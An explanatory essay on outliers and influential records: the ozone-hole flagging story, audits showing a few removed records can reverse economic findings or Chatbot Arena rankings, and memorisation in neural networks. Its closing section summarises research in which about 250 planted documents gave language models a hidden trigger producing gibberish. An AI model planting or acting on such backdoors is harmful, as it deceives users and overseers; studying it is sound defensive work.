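The best-known story about this danger concerns the Antarctic ozone hole. In May 1985, British scientists led by Joe Farman reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone, although NASA satellites had been measuring ozone for years. In the popular version, NASA's software had used robust statistics to discard the low readings as errors. In *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, Friedrich Pukelsheim (1990) tried to trace the story. Colleagues had heard it but had no facts, and a German newspaper that had printed a version had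 thrown away its material. Pukelsheim got an answer from Richard McPeters, the head of NASA's ozone processing team.

McPeters replied that the software never threw data away. It flagged readings below 180 Dobson units, the standard measure of total ozone, because no reliable reading that low existed before 1983. When the team processed the October 1983 data in mid-1984, it noticed a sudden increase in these flags. It checked the satellite data against the ground station at the South Pole, which was reporting about 300 units. The station's readings were wrong because its operators had measured at the wrong wavelengths. The team eventually decided that its data were sound and submitted a summary in late 1984 for a conference the following August, but Farman's paper came out first.

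The popular story is therefore wrong about both the deletion and the robust statistics, since the software used a fixed limit, but it has some basis. *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) explains that the software estimated ozone by comparison with 21 standard profiles, which ranged from 200 to 650 units. It could not reliably process readings far outside that range, which led to a "large rejection of data over Antarctica". The team had to extend the profiles downwards before it could map the hole. In *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, Gavin Schmidt (2017) judges the standard story "mostly true, but not quite" and puts more of the blame on poor communication between research groups.

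The participants disagree about how closely anyone was watching the flags. Bhartia and McPeters say that the team found the problem within hours of processing the data. Farman, in an oral history that a reader quotes below Schmidt's article, recalled that the software had flagged about 70% of the October data while "no-one was looking at it". An earlier case suggests that flags alone are not enough. Kleespies (2015), in *Discovering the ozone hole*, describes plotting failed readings from a 1970–71 satellite record for NASA in 1978. Those that failed because the ozone level seemed impossibly low were mostly over the Antarctic. Senior scientists discussed the plot for most of an hour without resolving the matter. Kleespies considers the pattern an early sign of ozone loss rather than the hole itself.

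NASA could go back to the low readings because it had kept them. Deleting a record removes its effect on the model, but an analyst who keeps no copy cannot later correct a mistaken deletion. Down-weighting keeps the record in the data and reduces its influence on the model, sometimes to zero, but nobody is likely to look at the record unless the software reports the weights. Flagging marks a record for inspection and leaves open whether the model should use it in the meantime. NASA's software both flagged the low readings and left them out of its ozone estimates.

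Nobody has time to inspect every flag in a large data set. The NASA instrument made about 50 million measurements a year, and some were bound to be faulty. Random faults should be scattered, so a sudden rise in flags or a cluster in one place is a better reason to investigate than any single flag. A broken sensor can also produce a cluster, so NASA compared its readings with those from a second instrument. That comparison can mislead if the second instrument is wrong, as happened with the South Pole readings.

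For regression, Rousseeuw advises running both a robust fit and least squares. If the two agree closely, the analyst can trust the least-squares result. If they differ, large residuals from the robust fit identify the records responsible. In the invented town, the mansion would be $600,000 above the robust line at its correct price and $660,000 below it at the mistyped price. The analyst could then check the sale documents and either correct the typing error or, if the price is correct, add a bend to the model for large houses.

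## How few records can reverse a conclusion?

To find out how many records a study's conclusion depends on, analysts can look for the smallest set whose removal would reverse it, for example by turning an estimated benefit into an estimated harm. This check is more direct than comparing a robust fit with least squares, which shows only whether outliers have moved the estimate. Statisticians have recently built fast tools for it and applied them to well-known economic studies and to rankings of AI models. In some cases, removing one or two records out of tens of thousands reversed the conclusion. Researchers still disagree about what this implies for the original conclusions.

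### Scoring, removing and refitting

Testing every possible set of records is infeasible. In their talk *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Giordano, Meager and Broderick (2022) count about 1.5 × 10⁵¹ ways to choose 15 of the 16,560 records in a trial of small loans in Mexico. At a thousandth of a second per regression, testing them all would take about 5 × 10⁴⁰ years.

The full account of the method, by Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, replaces this search with an approximation. Every record starts with a weight of 1, and removing it means lowering its weight to 0. Calculus gives the rate at which the result changes as the weight begins to fall, and the approximation assumes that this rate stays the same all the way to 0. The rate is the record's first-order influence score. For a regression line with one input, the approximate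 effect of a record on the slope is

(x − mean x)/Sxx × residual

This is the earlier deletion formula without the division by 1 − h.

To check whether removing a few records could turn a positive slope negative, an analyst calculates every record's score and sorts the list. The analyst adds up the scores, starting with the records that raise the slope most, until the total exceeds the slope. The analyst then removes those records and runs the regression again. If the new slope is negative, the reversal is certain, even if the scores were only rough approximations.

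The Mexican trial tested whether greater access to microcredit (very small loans) raised the profits of household businesses. The table shows what Broderick and colleagues found when they removed different sets of households. Effects are in US dollars per two weeks, adjusted for purchasing power.

| Households removed | Estimated effect on profit | Standard error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4.55 | 5.88 | No significant effect |
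| 1 | 0.40 | 3.19 | No significant effect, but the sign changes |
| 14 | −10.96 | 5.57 | Significant loss |
| 15 | 7.03 | 2.55 | Significant gain |

The trial could therefore appear to show that microcredit hurts or helps, depending on which 14 or 15 households the analyst leaves out. Either set is less than 0.1% of the sample.

The approximation was almost exact for the single household. Based on the household's score, we would expect removing it to raise the estimate by 4.95, from −4.55 to 0.40, and refitting without it gave 0.40. If the trial's two groups were equal in size, each had about 8,280 households. To move the difference between the group averages by $4.95, this household's two-week profit would then have to be about $41,000 away from its group's average. The household also accounted for about 70% of the squared standard error, which is why the standard error fell so much without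 it.

Broderick and colleagues ran the same check on six other microcredit trials. Reversing the sign of the estimated effect required removing one household in Ethiopia, 16 in Mongolia and between 6 and 14 in each of the other four countries. None of the seven original estimates was statistically significant, which makes the sign changes less surprising.

Stronger results can also be fragile. In 2008 the US state of Oregon held a lottery for places in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In data from a year later, those who gained coverage were healthier on all seven measures that Broderick and colleagues examined, and most of these results were very unlikely to be due to chance. Reversing the sign of a result required removing between 73 and 275 respondents, or 0.33% to 1.18% of the sample. For one measure, the number of days on which poor health did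 not disrupt usual activities, removing 10 people made the result statistically insignificant.

### Why a large sample can still be fragile

A large sample seems as if it should protect against this, and it does make standard errors smaller. The audit measures something else. Broderick and colleagues show that the largest change from removing a given share of the records is approximately

standard error × √n × shape

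The shape depends mainly on the share of records removed. When 1% are removed, it is about 0.027 if the influence scores follow a bell curve, and it cannot exceed 0.1. With 10,000 records, √n is 100, so in the bell-curve case removing the worst 1% can move the estimate by about 2.7 standard errors. An estimate two standard errors from zero usually counts as statistically significant, yet it would fail this audit even if the data contained no outliers.

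With a million records, removing the same 1% can move the estimate by about 27 standard errors. The standard error shrinks as the sample grows because random variation averages out. The effect of the removed records does not average out, because an adversary chooses the ones that move the estimate furthest in the desired direction. A larger sample also gives the adversary more records to remove.

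This makes studies that find no significant effect especially likely to fail the audit. Their estimates lie within about two standard errors of zero, so a shift of at most that size can make them significant. If the scores follow a bell curve, removing 1% of the records is enough to cause that shift in any sample larger than about 5,400. The Mexican trial was three times that size, so it could hardly have passed.

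The small number of removals is more informative than the reversal itself. In the Mexican trial, removing one household was enough to reverse the sign because its profit was so extreme. If the influence scores had followed a bell curve, with the same estimate and standard error, the formula above shows that it would have taken about 31 households.

### When least squares withstands removals

Azar, Feldman and Nadler (2025), in *Robustness of OLS to sample removals*, take up this difference between a fixed share of the records and a handful. ("OLS" stands for ordinary least squares.) They assume that the records are independent draws from one population, that extreme values are about as rare as under a bell curve, and that no input is nearly a copy of a combination of others. Under these conditions, they prove that the largest change in a coefficient from removing any k of n records is, with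 high probability, at most a constant times

(k/n) × log(en/k)

where e is about 2.718 and the logarithm is natural. For 10 removals from 10,000 records, this expression is 0.0079. For 10 removals from 100,000 records, it is 0.0010. Even an adversary's best choice of ten records therefore matters less and less as a well-behaved sample grows.

Azar and colleagues also prove that least squares is not robust when an adversary can remove a fixed share of the records. This agrees with Broderick and colleagues, and the two groups differ mainly in emphasis. Broderick and colleagues stress that fragility can occur in sound data. Azar and colleagues reply that when removing a handful of records changes the coefficients drastically, the cause is probably heavy-tailed data, correlated records or nearly redundant inputs, and the analyst should find out which.

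The theorem does not give a safe number of removals for a particular study, because the constant depends on the data and its general form is not specified. Azar and colleagues checked the predicted pattern on a standard dataset of 442 diabetes patients, which has few extreme values. They removed up to 44 patients, chosen to change the coefficient for body mass index as much as possible. The change grew with the number of removals much as the formula predicts, once they scaled the predicted curve to fit the results.

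Their main test case is a study of Progresa, a Mexican programme that gave cash to poor households in 320 of 506 rural villages, chosen at random. The original researchers found that consumption rose among the poor and also among their better-off neighbours, who received no cash. Broderick and colleagues had found that removing three households made the neighbours' result statistically insignificant in each of the last two survey periods. The original researchers had already deleted consumption values above 10,000 pesos, so Broderick and colleagues took this as evidence that trimming outliers doesn't necessarily make a result robust.

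However, a limit of 10,000 pesos removed only the most extreme values. In the second period, consumption among the better-off households averaged 226 pesos, with a standard deviation of 273. Azar and colleagues found that removing 21 of these households, whose consumption averaged 2,670 pesos, reversed the sign of the estimated effect. In the third period, one of the removed households had consumed 7,470 pesos, about 27 standard deviations above the mean. The trimmed data were still heavy-tailed, so heavy tails could still explain the fragility.

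Azar and colleagues then repeated the search with Huber's loss, which limits the influence of large residuals. The table gives the estimated effect in pesos and how many records their search had to remove to reverse its sign.

| Households and period | Records | Least-squares effect | Removals needed | Huber effect | Removals needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, first | 10,781 | 16.53 | 224 | 14.16 | 570 |
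| Poor, second | 9,489 | 28.65 | 314 | 22.13 | 817 |
| Poor, third | 10,368 | 32.52 | 555 | 26.00 | 1,145 |
| Better-off, first | 4,543 | −5.53 | 5 | −0.52 | 5 |
| Better-off, second | 3,769 | 23.19 | 21 | 11.21 | 124 |
| Better-off, third | 4,191 | 21.12 | 26 | 13.42 | 162 |

Huber's method required two to six times as many removals in every case except an estimate that had never been statistically significant. Azar and colleagues say that the robust estimates align closely with the original ones, which seems to reaffirm the study. This is fair for the signs and for the estimates for poor households, but for better-off households the Huber estimate is only about half the original in the second period and less than two-thirds of it in the third.

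The gap matters because the two methods treat a few large gains differently. If the programme greatly increased consumption in a small number of better-off households, the average effect really was large, and Huber's method understates it. If those households' figures were errors or coincidences, the lower estimate is closer to the truth. Telling which is the case requires more information about the households than either fit provides.

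A second reanalysis involved correlated records, with one for each country and year. The economist Luis Martinez compared official GDP figures with satellite measurements of countries' brightness at night to test whether autocracies exaggerate their growth. Using data on 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, Martinez estimated that autocracies overstated growth by about 35%. Martinez also found that removing 136 of the 3,895 records would reverse the sign of the result. Other researchers later found a set of only 110 records, or 2.8%, whose removal would do the same.

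Azar and colleagues point out that the 110 records come disproportionately from a few countries and from the earliest and latest years. A country's GDP and brightness in one year closely resemble those of the year before, so dropping ten years of one country removes much less independent information than dropping ten unrelated records. Counting records therefore makes the result look more fragile than it is. With Huber's loss, the estimate fell slightly, from 0.021 to 0.018, and reversing it required removing 170 records.

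### Two votes at the top of a leaderboard

A conclusion can also be fragile when no record can have an extreme outcome. Chatbot Arena is a website where users send a prompt to two AI models and vote for the better answer. AI companies have used its rankings to compare their products. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) audited 57,477 historical votes from a time when two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top two places.

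Chatbot Arena turns votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank sports teams. Each competitor i has a score θᵢ, and the probability that i beats j is

1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring model a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. A computer finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss, and ranks the models by score.

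This is a form of regression with a yes-or-no outcome, so every vote has an influence score. A vote's residual is the outcome (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) minus the predicted probability of a win. If a model with a 95% chance of winning wins, the residual is 0.05, and if it loses, the residual is −0.95. An upset can therefore affect the scores far more than an expected result.

Removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, changed which model ranked first. In both votes, a version of GPT-4 had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 45th in one case. One user had asked how to package Python code, and the other wanted ideas for programming projects to put on a CV. Huang and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5.1, to judge which answer a typical user would have preferred, and it picked GPT-4's both times. The two users may have voted carelessly or had unusual tastes.

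The table compares this result with those for other data sets in the study. The last column shows how often the leader stayed the same when Huang and colleagues deleted 1% of the records at random, in 100 runs for each data set.

| Data set | Records | Targeted removals that changed the leader | Share | Leader unchanged after random 1% deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% | 77% |
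| NBA basketball games | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% | 100% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% | 100% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.094% | 100% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% | 100% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% | 100% |

Randomly deleting 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes removes about 575 of them, yet the leader kept its place in 77 of 100 runs. Such a deletion has only about a one in 10,000 chance of including both decisive votes. Random deletion shows what ordinary data loss might do, whereas the audit shows the worst that losing a few votes could do. The lead was still thin, because random deletion changed the leader in the other 23 runs, which it never did in any other data set.

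Removing a few votes could change the leader in Chatbot Arena mainly because the top two models had nearly equal scores. A small change in the scores is enough to reverse a small lead, even when the scores are stable. When Huang and colleagues took out every comparison involving the second-placed model, changing the leader required 38 removals, and when they took out the models in second to fifth place, it required 63. Heavy-tailed outcomes do not explain the result, because a single vote can't be 27 standard deviations from the mean.

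Chatbot Arena also publishes a more cautious ranking, in which models share a place if their confidence intervals overlap. Changing the group in first place took 29 votes instead of two. That is still only 0.05% of the data, but this ranking shows that the votes cannot reliably separate the leading models.

The MT-bench ranking was much harder to overturn. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because its 80 questions were carefully designed and its human judges were experts, mostly graduate students. That is plausible, but MT-bench also covers only six models, and its top model may have had a larger lead. We can't tell from this comparison which explanation is right.

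### How an audit can miss fragility

The refit at the end of an audit rules out false alarms, but it cannot reveal a fragile result if the search picked the wrong records. First-order scores understate the effect of high-leverage records. In the six-record example, removing the bad record at (15, 0) makes the slope positive, but an analyst who relied on the scores without refitting would conclude that no single removal could do so.

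A refit would correct that mistake, because the bad record still has the largest score. With a more extreme outlier, even a refit may not help. In their earlier paper on regression, Huang and colleagues audited their data set with one record a million units away. That record's residual was so small that its score was almost zero, so the audit selected an ordinary record instead, and removing it did not reverse the slope.

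Calculating the exact effect of removing each record solves the problem for a lone outlier, but not for a group whose members mask one another. Huang and colleagues generated 1,000 records around a line with a slope of −1 and added ten far to the right and well above it. The fitted slope was 0.52 with all the records and −0.99 without the ten, which made up just under 1% of the data. Neither adding up first-order scores nor adding up the exact individual effects found this reversal. Both methods selected a mix of ordinary and distant records to remove, and the slope stayed positive when the line was refitted without them.

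A greedy search did find all ten. It removes the most influential record, refits the model, recalculates every score and repeats. Each removal reduces the group's effect on the fitted line, so the influence of the remaining members becomes visible. Azar and colleagues used this kind of search for the cash-transfer data. Greedy search takes more computing time, but the version that calculates exact effects was the only method that never failed in the tests by Huang and colleagues.

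Even a greedy search can miss the smallest set, because it always starts with the record that has the largest individual influence. The most influential set may not include that record, as in Konrad and Kuschnig's five-record example. An exact search avoids this error by comparing whole sets, but the number of possible sets limits where it is practical. Without an exact search, a published count such as the 92 votes for MT-bench is only an upper limit on the number of removals needed.

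Another approach calculates a guaranteed limit on how much removing any k records could change the result. If the limit is smaller than the estimate, removing k records cannot reverse the estimate's sign. An unsuccessful search cannot prove this. Ittai Rubinstein and Samuel Hopkins published such a method in 2025, and Azar and colleagues tested it on simulated data. With one input and up to 5% of the records removed, the method's upper limit was at most 1.3 times Azar and colleagues' own theoretical lower limit. With 200 inputs, the upper limit became too loose to be useful once more than about 3% of the records were removed.

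These searches don't show whether the influence they find is greater than sound data would produce. Every sample has a most influential set of records, and a search over trillions of sets will find one with a considerable effect. Konrad and Kuschnig's 2025 paper, the source of the sparrow example, addresses this with a significance test. The analyst calculates the range in which the greatest influence is likely to fall by chance alone, then compares the observed influence with that range. Such a test could distinguish a trial in which 31 households reverse a weak estimate from one in which a single household does.

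### Reading a failed audit

If refitting without certain records reverses a result, the result certainly depends on them. Those records may still be correct, and the original estimate may still be the best available. The search chose them because they supported the original conclusion, so the estimate without them is biased against that conclusion. The result of removing 15 households in Mexico is therefore not evidence that microcredit raises profits.

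How much a failure matters depends on how the result will be used. Giordano and colleagues give the example of a farmer who needs an average yield of 170 bushels per acre to make a profit and harvests 200. The farmer has made a profit even if a few exceptional plots account for the difference. A distant friend who wants to copy the farmer's methods has more reason to worry, because the friend's land may have no such plots. Policymakers are usually in the friend's position, since they apply a study's findings to other people, in other places and later years.

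Broderick and colleagues therefore advise researchers to keep a result that fails, but to be more cautious about applying it to even slightly different populations. Researchers can also use the list of influential records to check whether the Mexican household's profit was a typing error, whether the records all come from a few countries, or whether two models are so close that a ranking should show them as tied.

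If the records are correct, collecting more data of the same kind may not be enough. Giordano and colleagues recommend a study with greater statistical power for the Mexican question, and stress that this means more than a larger sample. Researchers could, for instance, measure each household's profits several times, so that one exceptional fortnight would affect the result less.

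## What does a neural network do with odd records in its training data?

A large neural network can usually fit an odd record without changing its predictions for ordinary cases very much. A straight line can't do this, because it has only two coefficients to adjust. A polynomial with six coefficients can, which makes it a simple stand-in for a network. The six records from the earlier example were five on the line y = x, at x = 1 to 5, and a bad one at (15, 0). Only one polynomial of degree five or less passes through all of them:

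y = x − (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4)(x − 5)/16,016

The product is zero at each of the five ordinary records, so the curve meets y = x there. At x = 15 the product is 240,240, and dividing by 16,016 gives 15, so the curve falls to 0. Between x = 1 and x = 5, the curve stays within 0.0003 of y = x. It is still nearly right at x = 10, where it predicts 9.06, but at x = 20 it predicts −67.

The table compares the polynomial with the least-squares line and with a method that joins neighbouring records by straight segments and extends the last segment. The final column shows how far the prediction at x = 10 moves if someone also misrecords the outcome at x = 3 as 4.

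| Method | x = 3 | x = 10 | x = 20 | Change at x = 10 after a small error at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct pattern | 3 | 10 | 20 | none |
| Least-squares line | 2.81 | 1.73 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Fifth-degree polynomial | 3 | 9.06 | −67 | 225 |
| Joined segments | 3 | 2.5 | −2.5 | none |

Like the polynomial, a network has enough adjustable numbers to reproduce the bad record while leaving nearby ordinary cases almost unaffected, and it can also fail badly beyond the range of its data. They differ when the ordinary records contain small errors, as nearly all real data do. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) calls polynomial interpolation catastrophic because its error on new cases grows without limit as noisy records accumulate, and finds that networks trained to fit every record are much more stable. A ReLU network with one input consists of straight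 pieces, so the joined segments are a closer model of it than the polynomial is.

### Measuring memorisation

Most research on this subject concerns classification, where the outcome is a label such as "plane" or "bird". A network has memorised a record if it gets the label right only because that record was in its training data. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turned this into a formula:

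memorisation = P(right label after training with the record) − P(right label after training without it)

The probabilities are over the random elements of training, such as the initial weights. If a network labels an odd photograph correctly in 95% of training runs that include it and 10% of those that don't, the memorisation of that photograph is 0.85. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in the survey *SoK*, describe this quantity as a record's influence on its own prediction, which makes it similar to leverage.

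Feldman also shows that average memorisation equals, in expectation, the gap between a network's accuracy on its training records and on new cases. A network that gets 98% of its training records and 78% of new cases right therefore has an average memorisation of about 0.20. A large gap is the usual sign of overfitting, but Usynin and colleagues argue that memorisation differs from overfitting, because memorising certain records can raise accuracy on new cases.

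Masking affects this measure as it does Cook's distance. If the training data contain two nearly identical odd photographs, the network can still learn the label from one when the other is removed. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* that neither photograph then gets a high score, even if the network has memorised both.

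### Why accuracy on rare subgroups may require memorisation

A class such as photographs of birds contains many subgroups, which differ in species, angle and background. Feldman models each class as a mixture of subgroups, a few common and many rare. The rare ones form the "long tail" of the data. Many subgroups will have exactly one record in the training set, and the model may be unable to predict that record's label from the others.

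If the lone record comes from a subgroup that makes up about 1/n of all cases, memorising its label lets the model get that whole subgroup right, which reduces the error rate by about 1/n. If the record is an oddity that will hardly ever recur, memorising it brings almost no benefit but does little harm, because few future cases will resemble it. A single record doesn't give the training algorithm enough information to distinguish these two situations, so a model that ignores every lone record also loses the accuracy it could have gained on small subgroups.

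Feldman's theorem puts a price on this loss:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × expected number of lone records the model gets wrong

Here τ is the average share of all cases that belong to a subgroup, given that the subgroup appears exactly once in the training data. Feldman's example has 50,000 records and 50,000 subgroups, in which the second most common subgroup is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the records are the only ones from their subgroup, and τ is about 0.47/n. A model that guesses among ten equally common labels gets nine-tenths of these lone records wrong, which adds 0.9 × 0.17 × 0.47, or about 7 percentage points, to its error. The lowest achievable error in this example is about 15%.

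The argument extends to some mislabelled records. If a lone record's label is more likely to be right than any alternative, the best policy is to memorise it, even though some such labels will be wrong. But memorising a mislabelled record from a common subgroup is unnecessary, because the network can learn the correct label from similar records, and it can do harm.

Feldman's theory applies when the algorithm has no other evidence about the record. A person who can look at the photograph, or check the documents for an odd house sale, may be able to tell whether a record is rare but correct or simply a mistake. The theory therefore gives no reason to leave known errors in the data. It does explain why automatically removing records that don't fit the pattern, as a trimmed regression does, can reduce accuracy when the data contain many small subgroups.

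### The evidence from 2020

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) ran the first large test of the theory on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Measuring memorisation directly would have meant retraining the network many times without each photograph in turn, so they trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the photographs. Each photograph was in the training data of about 1,400 networks and absent from about 600, and comparing the two groups gave an estimate of its memorisation. The same networks showed how much each training photograph affected the accuracy on each test photograph.

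About 32% of the training photographs had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. So the memorised photographs were slightly more useful than average, even though they included mislabelled images and images with no recognisable object.

The theory also predicts that some cases will depend on a single record. Feldman and Zhang looked for memorised training photographs whose removal would lower the chance of a correct label on a particular test photograph by at least 15 percentage points. They found them for 1,462 test photographs, or 2.9% of the test set, and 1,298 of these depended on just one odd-looking training photograph out of more than a million. In most pairs, the training and test photographs looked similar.

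### What happens when training suppresses memorisation

More recent studies have interfered with memorisation to see which cases the network then handles worse. Becker and colleagues gave every training photograph a random second label and trained an extra output layer to predict it from the network's internal features. The layer can succeed only if those features identify individual photographs. On ImageNet, it was right about 70% of the time by the end of normal training. Becker and colleagues then added a penalty that pushed the network towards features that could not be used to predict the random labels.

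The penalty raised test accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 percentage points, to 68.5%, and helped much more when some of the training labels were wrong. It stopped helping on ImageNet when only a small part of the training data was used. On CIFAR-100, a much smaller collection of tiny images, it lowered accuracy, partly because some test images are near-copies of training images. In a version of ImageNet with deliberately unequal class sizes, the penalty prevented the network from learning classes with fewer than 80 training photographs.

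The result for small classes fits Feldman's theory well, but the two research groups measured different things. The random-label test shows whether the network can recognise a record, while the 2020 measure shows whether the network needed that record to get its label right. On CIFAR-100, photographs' scores on the two had almost no correlation (0.08). The penalty also moved some of the memorisation into earlier layers instead of removing it.

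Memorising odd records can help a network handle new combinations of them, as well as close matches. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, trained networks to add up three handwritten digits. They also assigned values from 0 to 9 to ten unfamiliar characters and showed each character only once in training. Each test case contained two of these characters, a combination the networks had never seen. Three networks that processed each image separately before combining the results did well when they had memorised the training data. A strong penalty on large weights, which prevented memorisation, multiplied their test loss by 5 to 16. A fourth network, which mixed the three images together from the first layer, failed with or without the penalty. The networks were small and the task was artificial. The penalty also restricts everything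 a network learns, so the loss of memorisation may not explain all of the increase in test loss.

Differentially private training limits what anyone can infer about a single person's record. At each step, it caps how far any record can move the weights, much as Huber's loss caps a record's influence on a fitted line, and then adds random noise. Feldman cites a comparison in which private training lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits, and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that on two standard image collections, ordinary training gave nearly equal accuracy on typical and atypical images, while private training did markedly worse on the atypical ones. The paper's analysis of a simple network attributes this to both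 the cap and the noise, which weaken the small, specific patterns that rare cases depend on.

### When fitting noise is harmless

Fitting wrong labels in common subgroups has no such benefit, though it does little harm in some models. Researchers call this benign overfitting. The model fits every noisy record, but its error on new cases still approaches the lowest achievable level as the amount of training data grows.

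*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) compares five methods on an artificial task with 4,096 training records, about 15% of them mislabelled. Even a perfect model would get 15% of new cases wrong, because their labels contain the same noise. All five had an error of 0.1% on the training records.

| Method | Error on new cases above the lowest achievable |
|---|---|
| Look-up table for training records, majority vote for new cases | 0.1 points |
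| Random forest (averages many decision trees) | 0.5 points |
| Gradient boosting (adds trees that correct earlier ones) | 6.4 points |
| Nearest neighbour (copies the most similar record) | 12.5 points |
| Single decision tree | 13.1 points |

The first method, which Nikolaou designed for the purpose, shows how overfitting can be benign. For any input that appeared in training, it returns the stored label, right or wrong. For a new input, it takes a vote among the training records that match it on the one informative feature, so a single wrong label has almost no effect. Nearest neighbour stores the same wrong labels but copies them to new cases. None of the five methods is a neural network, but the comparison shows that we cannot tell harmless from harmful fitting by training error alone.

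Linear regression can similarly store noise with little effect on new predictions if it has far more inputs than records. Suppose each record has D irrelevant inputs, each randomly +1 or −1, besides the useful ones. The model can absorb an error of size e in one record by changing the weight on each irrelevant input by e/D, matching the sign of the change to the sign of the input. For that record, the changes add up to e. A new case has an unrelated pattern of signs, so most of the changes cancel, leaving an effect of about e/√D. With 10,000 irrelevant inputs, an error of 15 moves a typical new prediction by about 0.15.

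Errors of typical size e in n records together shift a new prediction by about e × √(n/D), which is small only if D is much larger than n. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) proved a general version of this condition for the fit with the smallest weights, in which the number of directions that don't matter for prediction must be much larger than the number of records.

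Many real problems don't meet this condition, because the number of input variables stays fixed while the records accumulate. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that almost all results on benign overfitting in neural networks assume more dimensions than records, and it studies the fixed-dimension setting because that is often more realistic. The shape of the data matters too. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that some fitting methods can be benign for inputs that follow a bell curve but not for inputs with other distributions, or the reverse.

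Neural networks that fit wrong labels seem to fall between benign overfitting, which does little harm to predictions on new data, and catastrophic overfitting, which ruins them. Mallinar and colleagues trained image classifiers to tell animals from vehicles after flipping some of the training labels. When the networks fitted every label, their error on new images rose with the share of flipped labels, and adding more data did not remove the effect, which the researchers call tempered overfitting. When training stopped early, before the networks had fitted the wrong labels, those labels did little harm.

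Early stopping may have the same drawback as other limits on memorisation. Becker and colleagues cite research showing that networks learn widely shared patterns first and individual exceptions later. Stopping training between these stages would prevent the network from memorising many wrong labels, but also some of the lone records it needs to handle rare cases.

### Outliers that pull in opposite directions

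Odd records can also affect the course of training, which helps determine which of many possible solutions a network reaches. Least squares normally has only one best line, so the way it is found doesn't affect the result.

Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, tracked the loss on every training image while a network learned to sort small photographs into ten classes. After each step they picked out the images whose loss had risen or fallen most. These formed pairs of small groups that shared a strong feature but needed opposite responses to it. One pair was planes against a blue sky and other objects against a blue sky. When the network links sky more strongly to "plane", its loss falls on the first group and rises by a similar amount on the second.

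Early in training, the network settles on a compromise between the two groups. Whether it stays there depends on the size of the training steps. If a weight is slightly away from its balance point, each step multiplies the distance by

1 − step size × curvature

where curvature measures how sharply the loss bends as the weight changes. If the step size times the curvature is 0.5, the distance halves each time. If the product is 2.1, the multiplier is −1.1, so the weight overshoots to the other side and ends up 10% further away. After 25 such steps the distance has grown more than tenfold. Bright skies produce large numbers inside the network, which makes the curvature high, and the curvature tends to increase as training proceeds.

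The loss on planes with sky and the loss on other objects with sky then swing in opposite directions, by growing amounts. Both groups are small, so the average loss barely changes until the swings become large enough to cause a spike. After the spike, the network either relies less on the sky or moves to a different solution. Rosenfeld and Risteski suggest that this is useful because it discourages shortcuts such as "sky means plane". With very small steps, the swings didn't occur, and the network's response to such features kept growing.

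Rosenfeld and Risteski found the same pattern in several kinds of image network and in a language model, where a colon is usually followed by either the word "the" or a new line. It also appeared in a network fitted to evenly spaced points on a smooth curve, which contained no outliers in the ordinary sense. Whether a record is an outlier here depends on the network's internal features, so a check of the raw data could miss it. The evidence is limited because they grouped the images by eye, and they don't claim a complete explanation.

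Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) tested cause and effect more directly in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*. They trained a network to tell cars from trucks until the step size times the highest curvature of the loss reached 2. They then continued training two copies, one with the same step size and one with half that size. With the original step size, the loss fell faster on artificially distorted images far from the rest and on typical images with wrong labels. With the smaller step size, it fell faster on ordinary images and on those near the boundary between the two classes. Choosing a step size to make training efficient therefore also affects which records the network learns best.

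This advantage largely disappeared when Kwag and colleagues moved the distorted images equally far in random directions instead of all in the same direction, so distance from the other images was not enough to produce it. With another common loss function, only the mislabelled images had the advantage. It also weakened as the number of classes increased, so it may matter less for networks that distinguish hundreds of categories.

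### A fixed number of planted documents

Sometimes people plant odd records in training data deliberately. Language models learn from vast amounts of text, much of it from public websites that outsiders can edit. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied how many planted documents it takes to change a model's behaviour. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data that included documents designed to make the model produce gibberish after a particular phrase.

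About 250 planted documents were enough at every model size, while 100 were not. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, so the planted share of the training text fell from 0.0035% to 0.00016%, but the effect was no weaker. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a similar planted behaviour.

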